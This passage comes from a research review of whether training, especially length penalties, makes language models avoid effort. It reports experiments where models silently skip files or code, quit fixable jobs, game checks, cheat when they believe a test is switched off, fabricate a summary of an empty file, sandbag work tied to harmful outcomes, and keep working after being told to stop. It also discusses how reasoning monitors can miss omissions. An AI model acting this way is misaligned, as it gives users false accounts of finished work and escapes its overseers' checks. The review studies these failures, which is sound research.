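The penalty had almost no measured effect on ordinary conversation. A language model judged how two copies of Qwen3-4B, one trained at α = 0.4 and one at α = 0, answered 100 real requests from WildBench. It checked for confident falsehoods, confusion, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information, and found very similar results for both. This counts against a broad disposition to do less. But a sample of 100 could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points, and the judge saw only the final answers. Many chat requests also involve little work that a model could skip. All the models in these experiments were small, and the effects might be weaker or stronger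 in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### The dispute over stated reasoning

A user might read a model's chain of thought to check whether the model skipped something. This helps only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

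Arora and Zanette concluded that length penalties make reasoning less faithful, after searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The 2026 researchers concluded the opposite. They used 5,000 questions and had a language model judge whether the reasoning cited the hint as a reason for the answer.

The two measures disagree when a model writes that the professor suggests A, says it should work the problem out for itself, and then picks A. A keyword search counts this as faithful, but the stricter measure does not. Suppose an unpenalised model and a penalised model each switch 100 answers to match the hint. The unpenalised model might mention the professor in 60 answers and give the hint as a reason in 20, compared with 45 and 35 for the penalised model. The penalised model would then be less faithful by the keyword search but more faithful by the stricter measure.

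The 2026 researchers applied both measures to Arora and Zanette's own models. When they counted mentions of the hint, they reproduced the original results within the margin of error for all but one version. They managed this only after trying different positions for the hint, which changed the rates a great deal. On the stricter measure, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased. It also rose in the two models the researchers trained themselves, roughly in proportion to how much the training had shortened reasoning on mathematics.

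Faithfulness already varied with answer length before training, so the penalty might have raised faithfulness only by producing more answers of the lengths that tend to be faithful. The researchers tested this by combining the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness at each length with the penalised model's mix of lengths. This predicted about 41% of the increase at the strongest penalty, leaving the rest unexplained. When asked afterwards, the penalised model also acknowledged more often than the original that a hint mentioned in its reasoning had influenced its answer, even when both models were given the same reasoning.

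To find a habit that might explain the change, the researchers counted how often models wrote "wait", a sign of reconsidering. Training with the penalty made the word rarer per token on mathematics problems, but among answers that followed a hint, its rate was about the same with and without the penalty. So the drop in "wait" did not clearly carry over from mathematics, although the shorter answers did.

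Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether a chain of thought that leaves out a hint is unfaithful, since it can be incomplete without being misleading. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given larger token budgets. This fits Arora and Zanette's finding, because pressure to be brief would then remove some mentions. Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

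The dispute could be tested on larger models, since *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from Redwood Research, finds that hint tests remain largely usable on newer models. But a comment on Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. Stopping early may take even less, so a model could become more open about hints in these tests and still leave out code without saying so, as Qwen3-4B did.

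### Why silent omissions are hard to detect

When a developer can't see how much effort an agent made, a readable chain of thought can provide evidence beyond the result, and the developer can have another model monitor it. How much this helps depends on whether the reasoning shows what the agent skipped.

Suppose an agent skips files in 10% of jobs, and a monitor catches 90% of the omissions the agent mentions in its reasoning and none of the others, with no false alarms. If the agent mentions every omission, a job that passes the monitor has about a 1% chance of containing one. If it mentions only a third of them, the chance is about 7.2%. If it mentions none, the chance is still 10%.

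OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor, because they encourage models to compress it. An example from Arora and Zanette shows one form this can take. They asked a model to convert $300, half into pounds and half into euros, and to compare the two amounts. At α = 0.2, the model did the arithmetic in its reasoning. At α = 0.4, its reasoning was only a three-sentence plan, and it did all the arithmetic in the final answer, where a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

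The missing code is also easy to detect without reading the model's reasoning, since a program can compare the list of methods before and after. But if penalised models read less carefully and do not mention it, this will not show in their output or their reasoning.

### Low effort without a length penalty

Training can also remove work when the reward does not depend on length, which is why the copies trained at α = 0 matter. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models with rewards for the format of a response. One reward required reasoning followed by an answer, and another also accepted an answer alone. Every run with the second reward ended with the model giving only an answer. Accuracy was lower than with required reasoning in 21 of 24 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the 12-billion-parameter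 Gemma 3 scored 86.4% with the second reward and 94.6% with the first.

Sanyal and colleagues then offered equal rewards for three formats of increasing complexity. A response could satisfy only one format, and the models always ended up using the simplest. In another experiment, a response in the most complex format also satisfied the two simpler ones and so earned all three rewards. The models still learned the simplest format first, even when the most complex was worth four times as much.

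They describe this as training following the path of least resistance and compare it to an agent minimising its effort, but it can be explained without assuming that the model avoids effort. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes produces. Suppose a model uses the simple format in 20% of its first attempts and the complex one in 0.1%. With eight attempts per problem, the simple format will appear at least once on 83% of problems and the complex one on fewer than 1%. Training then makes the simple format more common, so the complex one appears even less often.

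The model did not find the shortcut when a tighter limit was placed on how far training could move it, so the bare answers came from training and were not simply the model's original habit. A researcher who saw bare answers after length training might blame the length penalty, when the format reward would have produced them even without it. In that case, requiring the model to reason would bring the reasoning back, but removing the penalty would not.

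When two models are trained together, one can also end up contributing little and leaving the task to its partner, a pattern for which work from 2025 uses the term "lazy agents". A shared reward is enough to make this likely. Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of problems alone and 84% with its partner's help. If training compares four attempts with help and four without, the expected difference is 0.04 points, but random variation is about 0.27. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that the help is worth reinforcing.

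A small length penalty could then make idleness score higher than helping. At 0.0001 points per token, any help longer than 400 tokens loses more to the penalty than the 0.04 points it adds. The model may be idle only because it has a partner to do the work, which a researcher could check by giving it the task alone. If it then does the work, it has learned a role in a team rather than a general aversion to effort.

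### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Some patterns in these numbers, called directions, vary in strength with a property of the text, such as how long the reasoning will be. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs, which is called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

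In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda argue that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that long chains of thought do not reflect the minimum computation a task needs. The paper identifies internal directions associated with inefficiency and reports that steering the model along them, or removing them from its activations, improved the trade-off between token use and accuracy.

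So developers can change how much a model writes by acting on its internal state, without retraining it. But a saving that doesn't reduce accuracy does not meet the TRADE-OFF criterion. Tests on a penalised model that skips necessary work would be more relevant. If weakening a direction in that model's internal state made it resume the work, the direction would be a candidate for an internal cost.

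Finding a direction that predicts a behaviour is easier than finding one that controls it. The 2026 researchers looked for a direction for faithfulness by subtracting the average activations of unfaithful answers from those of faithful ones. This direction helped to classify new answers, but steering with it could only make the reasoning more faithful, never less. The researchers suspect it represented the habit of mentioning hints. A direction that predicts length could similarly represent the problem's difficulty or the number of steps in a plan.

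### A length forecast or an internal cost

A model with no aversion to effort could still benefit from a forecast of how long its answer will be, for example to fit within a limit. A walker can know that a route is ten miles long without minding the walk. To separate the two, suppose a model chooses between methods as if it gave each one the value:

*p̂* − κ*n̂*

Here *p̂* is the model's estimate of the chance of success, *n̂* is its forecast of the tokens needed, and κ is the weight it gives to each token. An internal penalty on length means κ is above zero. Length training could raise κ, but it could also distort *p̂* or *n̂*.

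Suppose that in the spelling test, checking by paragraph saves 2,500 tokens but almost never finds the error. A model that estimated this correctly would give up a method with a 94% chance of success only if κ were at least 0.0004, nearly four times the penalty in the earlier examples. A model that wrongly estimated both methods to be equally reliable would take the shorter one for any κ above zero. The same shortcut could therefore come from a strong aversion or from a slight preference for brevity combined with a mistake about the task.

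Steering could help to tell whether a direction represents a forecast of length or a penalty on it. Strengthening a forecast that the model also uses as a plan should make the model write more, while strengthening a penalty should make it write less and choose methods that take less compute. A penalty should also have no effect on a choice between two methods of equal length, and a large enough credit for success should outweigh it.

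In the 80-file case, a researcher could compare the activations of copies trained with and without a penalty just before they open the first file. If the penalised copy's activations predict that the job requires reading only 11 files, its estimate is too low, and clearer instructions might correct it. If both copies' activations predict all 80 but the penalised copy still stops at 11, the early stop isn't due to a low estimate. One possible explanation would then be an internal aversion to effort, which the researcher could test by looking for a direction in the activations that, when weakened, makes the agent open the other 69 files.

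## Choice experiments: do models prefer less work?

A model with an internal aversion to effort should pick the smaller job when it is free to choose. Researchers have offered finished models this choice, but not in the studies that compared copies of a model trained with and without a length penalty. The experiments on finished models are evidence about CHOICE but much weaker evidence about CAUSE, because developers rarely disclose how strongly they penalised length.

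### Short lists and long lists

Wang and colleagues offered 20 models from ten developers the choice between *n* and 2*n* items. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals and putting words in alphabetical order. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors for ideas such as regret, and joke expansions of acronyms.

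For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Metaphors need more text, so the choices for that task ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model made 900 choices. Each was prompted to name its choice on the first line, then complete that list without showing any working.

Eighty metaphors take far more text than 80 Roman numerals, so Wang and colleagues compared the tasks by tokens instead of items. For each model and task, they fitted a curve:

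chance of choosing the shorter list = logistic(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*)

Here *T* is the average number of tokens, including reasoning, that the model uses on the shorter list, and *b* measures how the preference changes when that length doubles. The tedium gap is the average of the tedious curve over the model's usual range of lengths, minus the same average for the creative curve. A model that picks the shorter list 70% of the time on tedious tasks and 40% of the time on creative ones has a tedium gap of 0.30. Most of the models had a positive gap, which the paper calls tedium aversion.

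A model can have a positive gap without preferring less work. For example, a model that picked the shorter list 45% of the time on tedious tasks and 20% on creative ones would have a gap of 0.25, but it would usually choose the longer list for both. To meet CHOICE, a model has to pick the shorter list more than half the time.

### A trend with capability

Wang and colleagues report that the gap grows with capability, which they measure by a model's combined score on many tests. The evidence is much stronger for models that always reason before answering than for models run without reasoning:

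| Models | Number | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 9 | 0.83 (*p* = 0.01) | 0.79 (*p* = 0.01) |
| No reasoning | 9 | 0.58 (*p* = 0.10) | 0.28 (*p* = 0.47) |
| All except Google's Gemini models | 17 | 0.49 (*p* = 0.05) | 0.40 (*p* = 0.11) |

The *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. With nine models in a group, one or two unusual ones can greatly change the result. Using six other measures of capability, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others.

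Among models run without reasoning, the trend came mainly from more capable models choosing the short tedious list more often. More capable reasoning models also chose the long creative list more often, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for less work.

Part of the trend could come from position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its position rather than its content. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B's bias was so strong that it would pick the first of two equally attractive questions about 94% of the time. Random ordering keeps position bias from favouring short lists, but the bias can still hide a preference. A model that always picked the first option would choose the short list half the time on every task, so its gap would be zero whatever it preferred. If weaker models have stronger position biases, their gaps will look smaller.

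### Is it only an aversion to length?

Wang and colleagues argue that tedium aversion is not "merely length aversion". If a model disliked every token equally, it would avoid 500 tokens of Roman numerals and 500 tokens of metaphors equally often. They also doubt that developers deliberately trained models to avoid tedium, since many customers want AI to take over tedious work.

This is a good argument against a single penalty on all text, but a weaker one against a penalty that a model learned only on some kinds of task. A program can check the answers to all three tedious tasks but to none of the creative ones. Developers often apply length penalties to checkable tasks such as mathematics, whereas they score open-ended writing with a reward model, which may favour length.

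Suppose training leaves a model with a penalty of 0.0001 points per token on checkable tasks and a bonus of 0.0001 points per token on open-ended ones. If the longer list takes 1,000 extra tokens, it would score 0.1 points lower than the shorter list for Roman numerals and 0.1 points higher for metaphors. The model would have a tedium gap even though tedium played no part in its choices. This would also explain why some models choose long creative lists, which a length penalty alone would not. The explanation remains a conjecture, because the training rewards of most of these models are secret and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise length rather than reward it.

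A tendency to avoid mistakes could produce a similar pattern. A model that gets each temperature right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. If its training rewarded only perfect answers, the shorter list would be the better choice even with no length penalty. A metaphor cannot be wrong in the same way. However, if this explanation is right, more capable models should show a smaller gap because they should make fewer mistakes, unless they are also better at predicting their mistakes.

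A researcher could separate the effects of tedium and checkability by adding tasks that are tedious but have no single right answer, such as writing 160 similar product descriptions, and tasks that are varied but checkable, such as a set of different logic puzzles. A model averse to tedium would shorten the product descriptions, while a model trained with a length penalty on checkable tasks would shorten its work on the puzzles. Offering the same choices to copies of one model trained with different length penalties would directly test whether the penalties cause the behavior.

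Wang and colleagues also had no base models (models trained only to predict text) to compare with the finished ones. People often write that sorting lists is dull, so a model might learn the preference from that text. If a base model already had the gap, length penalties could have widened it but not created it. If the gap appeared only after later training, a length penalty would be one possible cause among several, because that training also teaches a model a helpful character and a writing style.

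They also acknowledge that tokens may be a poor measure of effort. For example, a standard method of alphabetical sorting needs about 2.3 times as many comparisons for 160 words as for 80, although the finished list is only twice as long. A model told to show no working might therefore avoid the longer list because of work that doesn't appear in its output.

Examining a model's activations might help to identify what it responds to. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes training a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, to predict a model's choices among 10,000 tasks. But such a probe might only recognise a kind of task that the model happens to prefer. The proposed check is to change the context so that the model's preferences change, and see whether the probe's predictions change too. To test for tedium, a researcher could use a context that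 makes a long list of Roman numerals more attractive.

### Harder tasks and easier ones

Wang and colleagues ran two further choice experiments in which length was not the main difference between the options. In one, models chose which of two questions to answer, and nearly all preferred "leisure" questions. A language model had written these questions to match essays that models produced on topics of their choice. In the other, models chose between tasks from different industries and tended to favour professional and technical work over real estate.

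The researchers also gave each model free time with web access and a command line. More capable models made more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65) and used more of the ten turns available. If capable models had a general aversion to effort, they should have stopped sooner, since they had no assigned task.

Anthropic measures its models' task preferences as part of its research on whether the models have interests that deserve consideration. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes two tests. In the first, Anthropic wrote groups of tasks that differed in one property, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each task over a fixed set of others. In the second, the model chose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,640 realistic tasks.

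Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred harder tasks, though less clearly than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and it was more likely than Mythos 5 to avoid the hardest ones. It strongly preferred tasks that call for invention over tasks that reproduce existing knowledge, and this preference kept rising up to the most inventive tasks in the test. The most consistent effect across Claude models was an aversion to harmful tasks. Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

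Models usually need more reasoning for hard tasks and are more likely to fail at them. Both lower a task's value in the earlier formula, *p̂* − κ*n̂*, so a model that chose by this formula alone would prefer easy tasks. A preference for harder ones means that something else, such as how interesting or useful they are, outweighs any aversion to the extra tokens. The dip at the hardest tasks could be due to either the low chance of success or the amount of work, and the card's results do not separate the two.

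Difficulty also differs from workload. Checking 80 files is a lot of work, but it may be easy, and the routine is the same for each file. The preference for invention, which resembles tedium aversion, is therefore more relevant to that job than the preference for difficulty. Both findings suggest that models' choices depend more on the kind of work than on the amount.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models tended to rate coding tasks high and repetitive or exhaustive ones low. One of the repetitive tasks was to count from one to a billion, which no model could finish, so a low rating for it need not reflect tedium.

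The ratings did predict choices. When a model had to pick one of two tasks and then do it, and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. The ratings were much worse at predicting effort. Their correlation with the number of tokens in the answer was between 0.18 and 0.30, so they accounted for 3 to 9% of the variation in length. Part of this small correlation may arise because attractive tasks, such as explaining code, call for longer answers than unattractive ones.

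Nahum and colleagues then changed how they framed the tasks. Models were more likely to choose a task when promised $1,000 for success, but encouraging prompts like this did not reliably improve their work. Models gave shorter and worse answers when told that their effort would make no difference and that there was "no point in trying hard". This is weak evidence about motivation, since a model could treat this as permission to do less.

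### Do preferences change the work?

Wang and colleagues warn that models may work less hard on tasks they do not prefer, citing a UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). That study's results on performance are mixed. It measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. The preferences strongly predicted the models' donation advice, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

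Slama and colleagues tested whether preferences affected performance by telling the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

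The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or computer security skills. But each model attempted the security tasks only 400 times for its favourite recipients and 400 times for its least favourite, so they could have missed a difference of several percentage points. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which left the models less room to vary their effort.

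Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test with seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted the model's other choices 94% of the time. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. A panel of language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

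| Change to the prompt | How often its entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the work of any model on any of the four tasks. An instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had not been doing their best by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. Part of it may be length bias, because the instruction made the failure reports 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to favour longer ones. Changing the outcome altered the reports' length by less than two words.

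In the economic theory, an agent that maximises *w* × *P*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) should work harder when *w*, its reward for success, goes up. If a preferred outcome counts as a larger *w*, then Zhou and Ackerman raised the reward and the models worked no harder, although they could have. Most likely, choosing an outcome on a questionnaire does not make it a reward in this sense. The models might also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but the harmful outcomes were part of the same kind of story and did make the work worse.

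The results for harmful outcomes are the best evidence here that a model's attitude to a task's purpose can affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and excluded outright refusals. The remaining entries were worse than those written with no outcome at stake, especially the grant proposals. This looks more like sandbagging than effort aversion, because the amount of work was the same and only its purpose had changed.

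Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in tasks designed to measure preferences with their moves in strategic games. When not told to adopt a particular character, models appeared more concerned for others and the environment in the preference tasks, and favoured their own payoff more in the games. A preference for short lists might likewise disappear when the list is part of a real job.

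### Choosing a task and neglecting one

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the user let the model choose either list of temperatures to convert and gave no reason for wanting more of them converted. Choosing the shorter list therefore disobeyed no instruction and left the user no worse off. A model that prefers less work may still complete a long task when assigned one, just as an accountant who would rather give advice than sort receipts may still sort every receipt when that is the job. To neglect an assigned task, the model would also have to go against the instruction to complete it and whatever training it has had in following instructions.

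A forced choice measures how consistently a model prefers one option, but not how much it would give up to get it. Suppose an agent counts each token as a loss of 0.000001 points. If two lists are otherwise equal, it will choose the shorter one every time. In the earlier example, reading one of the 80 files takes 1,000 tokens, which this agent would count as a loss of 0.001 points, but reading the file is worth 0.05 points on average. The agent would therefore always choose 40 temperatures over 80 but still read every file. Its aversion would have to be more than 50 times stronger before it skipped one.

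A researcher could measure the strength of the aversion by testing what a model would give up to avoid work. Anthropic tests other preferences this way by asking its models to choose between a change in their own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, and a benefit to users. Mythos 5.1 chose the change in its circumstances in 25% of trades against helpfulness, but almost never when the alternative was preventing anything worse than a brief annoyance.

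The same design could offer an agent either 40 files or all 80, and vary the number of faults it should expect in the other 40. If the agent chose all 80 only when it expected at least two more faults, it would be treating 40,000 tokens as worth two missed faults, or 20,000 tokens per fault. That would be evidence for TRADE-OFF as well as CHOICE. Choosing 40 files would still not be shirking, which would mean accepting all 80 and leaving some unread without the user's knowledge.

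## Experiments that vary workload, credit and checking

To find out whether a model neglects assigned work, researchers have to vary the size of the job, the credit on offer or the chance that someone checks. The experiments in this section do this with models that are already trained. They come closer than choice experiments to testing TRADE-OFF and shirking, but none varied a length penalty in training, so they are weak evidence about CAUSE.

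### More errors, fewer attempts

In August 2026, researchers gave Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, a small program and asked it to set up an automatic check. The check had to block commits (changes saved to the project's history) while the code contained type errors, which are mistakes or gaps in how code describes the data it handles. The model then had to commit its own change with the check passing, and the researchers told it to fix any errors that came up. The program started with 10, 51 or 258 type errors, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

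| Errors in the code | Honest commits | Commits by a workaround | Quit without committing | Quitters who had edited nothing | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 56 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 |

Chance alone would produce a rise in quitting from 58 to 76 only about one time in 100. The quitters' behavior changed much more. With 10 errors, they typically ran the type checker six times and worked on repairs before giving up, while with 258 they typically ran it twice and repaired nothing. In one of the runs with 258 errors, the model set up the check, saw it block the commit, and reported after 19 seconds that this was "exactly what we wanted".

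Workarounds showed no clear trend as the job looked harder, although the researchers had expected more cheating. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 19 percentage points or more, so it might have missed a smaller one. Still, a larger job mainly led the model to leave the work undone rather than to fake the result more often.

TRADE-OFF also requires the model to give up some success, but it had little chance of complete success to give up. It honestly cleared 10 errors in only 15% of runs. If errors were equally hard and independent, it would clear 51 about once in 16,000 runs. The real chance is probably higher, because some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the number of errors, but none of the 100 runs cleared all 51.

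If the chance of success stays near zero however hard the agent works, even a slight aversion to effort makes quitting the best choice. Quitting is therefore consistent with an aversion of any strength. A model that simply recognised the task as hopeless would also quit.

A better test would change the workload without changing the chance of success. For example, researchers could give the model a tool that reliably repairs one error per use. A job with 258 errors would then take longer than one with 10 but be no harder. If the model had enough steps to finish the longer job but still quit it more often, the amount of work would be a much more likely cause.

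The experiment also stopped each run after 100 steps, which the researchers considered too few to repair 258 errors. The task prompt did not mention this limit, and most runs that quit did so long before reaching it, so the limit did not force them to quit. But because of the limit, the researchers could not learn whether runs that started repairs would have been able to finish them.

### A reflex to a large number

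The researchers interpret the quitting as a reflex, since the model seemed to react only to the number of errors. It had the details of every error but never worked out how much code the repairs would take, which was about one line per error.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Qwen-3-Coder-30B does not write out reasoning before it acts, so the lack of a written estimate does not show that it made none internally. The error count was also a fairly good guide to the amount of work, so a reflexive reaction to the count and a rough forecast of the work would produce the same behaviour. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding 258 errors that a single edit would remove. A model that reacted only to the count would still quit, while one that forecast the work would make the edit.

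A penalty on reasoning tokens is unlikely to cause quitting in a model that doesn't write any. A penalty on total output or on the number of steps could have contributed, but the experiment did not compare models with different training.

### Credit for part of the work

The researchers then kept the 258 errors and changed only the grading rules stated in the prompt. In one version, a clean commit would earn full credit and partial repairs would earn nothing. In the other, credit would be proportional to the number of errors fixed, even without a commit. No model received an actual reward in either version.

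With all-or-nothing credit, the model started a repair and verified it with the type checker in 1 run out of 100. It did so in 41 runs with partial credit and in 2 with the original prompt, which did not mention grading. The model used workarounds in 12 runs under each grading rule. None of the partial-credit runs finished the job, but 18 ran out of steps while still making repairs.

The result shows that a large error count does not always make the model quit. It also shows that in many of the cases where the model originally quit, it could have started work, so inability cannot explain why it had edited nothing. A user who valued partial repairs missed out on repairs the model could have made. This comes close to meeting TRADE-OFF.

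An agent averse to effort would respond this way, because partial credit makes each repair worthwhile even when the agent can't finish the whole job. The size of the credit also suggests that any such aversion is small. Each repair earned 1/258 of the total, or about 0.004 points, so a model that works for that reward behaves as if avoiding a one-line repair is worth less than 0.004 points to it.

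However, a model could also infer from the promise of partial credit that the user wants partial repairs. Under the original prompt, it could reasonably conclude that a partial repair was useless because the check would still block the commit. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the promise with a request to fix as many errors as possible, even if some remain. If that request produced just as many repairs, information about the user's wishes would be enough to explain the change.

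The model rarely mentioned grading when it described its work, doing so in 7 of the partial-credit runs and 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, where it did less work. A user who read only its reports would not have discovered how much the grading rule affected the amount of work it did.

### When someone is checking

Other researchers tested the effect of oversight in a 2026 study of task gaming, mainly using DeepSeek v4 Pro, a reasoning model. The error-count experiment borrowed its task from this study.

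On the version with 258 errors, DeepSeek left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually by writing a check that covered less than the user had asked for. The prompt was less explicit about fixing errors than the one in the later experiment. Task gaming fell when the researchers added that the check would be reviewed, and it fell more when the reviewer was a senior engineer than when it was a simple text-matching program. The model's reasoning included guesses about what each reviewer would notice.

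In a more realistic task, the model had to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. The prompt told it to submit the work only if it succeeded. A test that would normally enforce both requirements was temporarily switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek met the time limit by changing the chart's appearance, noticed that no test would catch this, and submitted the work anyway.

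The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before the model decided whether to cheat. When they added a message saying the test was working again, the cheating disappeared. A similar message saying the test was still off had little effect, so the model was responding to whether the test was working and not just to a reminder about it. This is strong evidence that oversight can affect whether the model cheats, although it comes from a rare kind of run.

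This case is weaker evidence of an aversion to effort. Before cheating, the model had worked for more than 100 steps and had once discarded all its changes and started again, which fits a strong drive to meet the target better than an aversion to work. Economists would recognise the cheating as a response to hidden action, where an agent's behaviour is hard to observe, but there is no sign that the model cheated to save effort.

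A check deters an agent only if the agent expects to fail it and has something to lose by failing. In another version of the chart task, the timing program gave unreliable results. DeepSeek often used this as an excuse to submit its work without a valid measurement, reasoning that the work would pass on a less busy computer. It submitted in 73 of 96 runs, and in 55 of 57 after the researchers announced that the test was working again. The model wrote that it could try again if the test failed.

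The study also tested partial credit. DeepSeek had to write a short program to identify prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the program to classify 7 as not prime. A correct program would earn 5/6 of a point under partial credit and nothing under all-or-nothing credit. The model tailored its answer to the faulty test more than ten times as often under all-or-nothing credit as under partial credit.

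Partial credit reduces the gain from cheating here from a full point to a sixth of a point. This smaller gain cannot fully explain why the model cheated less, because changing the size of the partial credit did not have the effect that a calculation of gains would predict. The researchers suggest that the model distinguishes mainly between total and partial failure. An honest solution took very little work, so partial credit must have reduced cheating for some reason other than making effort worthwhile.

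### Models that keep working

In the chart task, the researchers interrupted runs that were just short of the target with a message that the project had been cancelled, the company would delete all the work and "No further work is needed". Both DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently kept trying to make the chart faster. Gemini often continued even after an instruction to end the session immediately. If models had a general aversion to effort, we would expect them to stop when given permission.

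Gemini also did more than users asked on simpler jobs. When a user asked what a computing environment was for, Gemini took an average of 13.6 steps to investigate, and sometimes as many as 80, compared with an average of 4.9 for DeepSeek. In another test, Gemini had to find the value of a setting by following references from one file to the next. It kept following them as the researchers lengthened the chain to 100 files, although it could have given a plausible answer after reading the first.

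The last result is the closest to the case of the 80 files, and it counts against a general aversion to reading. However, each file in the chain points to the next, so a model that stops early plainly has not found the answer. In a folder of separate files, an agent can stop after any of them and write a report that looks complete.

The researchers suggest that these models care about solving problems for their own sake. Training may instead have taught them never to stop while a target remained unmet, as the essay on cheating in training predicted. In either case, any aversion to effort must have been weak in these settings or outweighed by something else. The same model can also do too much on one task and too little on another, so the number of steps it takes on a single task is a poor measure of its general disposition.

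### More reasoning and more gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that larger reasoning budgets slightly increased specification gaming. Specification gaming, which overlaps with task gaming, means taking an action that scores well but that the developer or user did not intend. If models cheated mainly to save effort, such as by taking a shortcut to avoid a long calculation, a larger budget might reduce cheating by making honest work easier to complete.

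The experiments covered leading models from 2025 in eight settings, including programming, sales and customer service. All six models tested at different reasoning levels gamed the task more often at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning, so gaming did not rise steadily with effort.

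Some of this gaming took more work than answering honestly. In one setting, models had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The honest response was to skip that file or report the problem, but models often invented a summary because the grading program accepted any answer in the right format. An effort-averse model would have had good reason to leave that summary out.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained models gamed tasks 32% to 170% more often. The rise was much larger in the programming settings, perhaps because training had included many programming tasks. Part of the rise may also reflect greater skill, since some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before this training. The comparison does not separate the effect of length penalties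 from that of other parts of training, but it shows that reinforcement learning can increase fake completion for reasons other than saving tokens.

### A game with an announced cost

In the experiments so far, researchers did not know how much of a burden the work was to the model, if it was one at all. Malenfant's game, mentioned earlier, solves this problem by stating the burden in points. Each of two players sees the values of several options but not which one is unsafe. Only the other player can find that out, by giving up a fee of *k* points and an easy question worth 0.35 points, and can then post a warning. The pair earns a shared reward if both choose their best safe option.

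In the controlled version, a script plays the partner. The shared reward is worth 1 point in total, and the tested model receives a share α of it. If the model pays the fee, the pair succeeds. If it answers the easy question instead, the pair fails. The model also earns 0.15 points for its own final choice in both cases, so its payoffs are:

- paying: 0.15 + α − *k*
- not paying: 0.15 + 0.35

Paying is better for the model when α is greater than 0.35 + *k*. The boundary at which a self-interested player should switch is therefore:

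α\* = 0.35 + *k*

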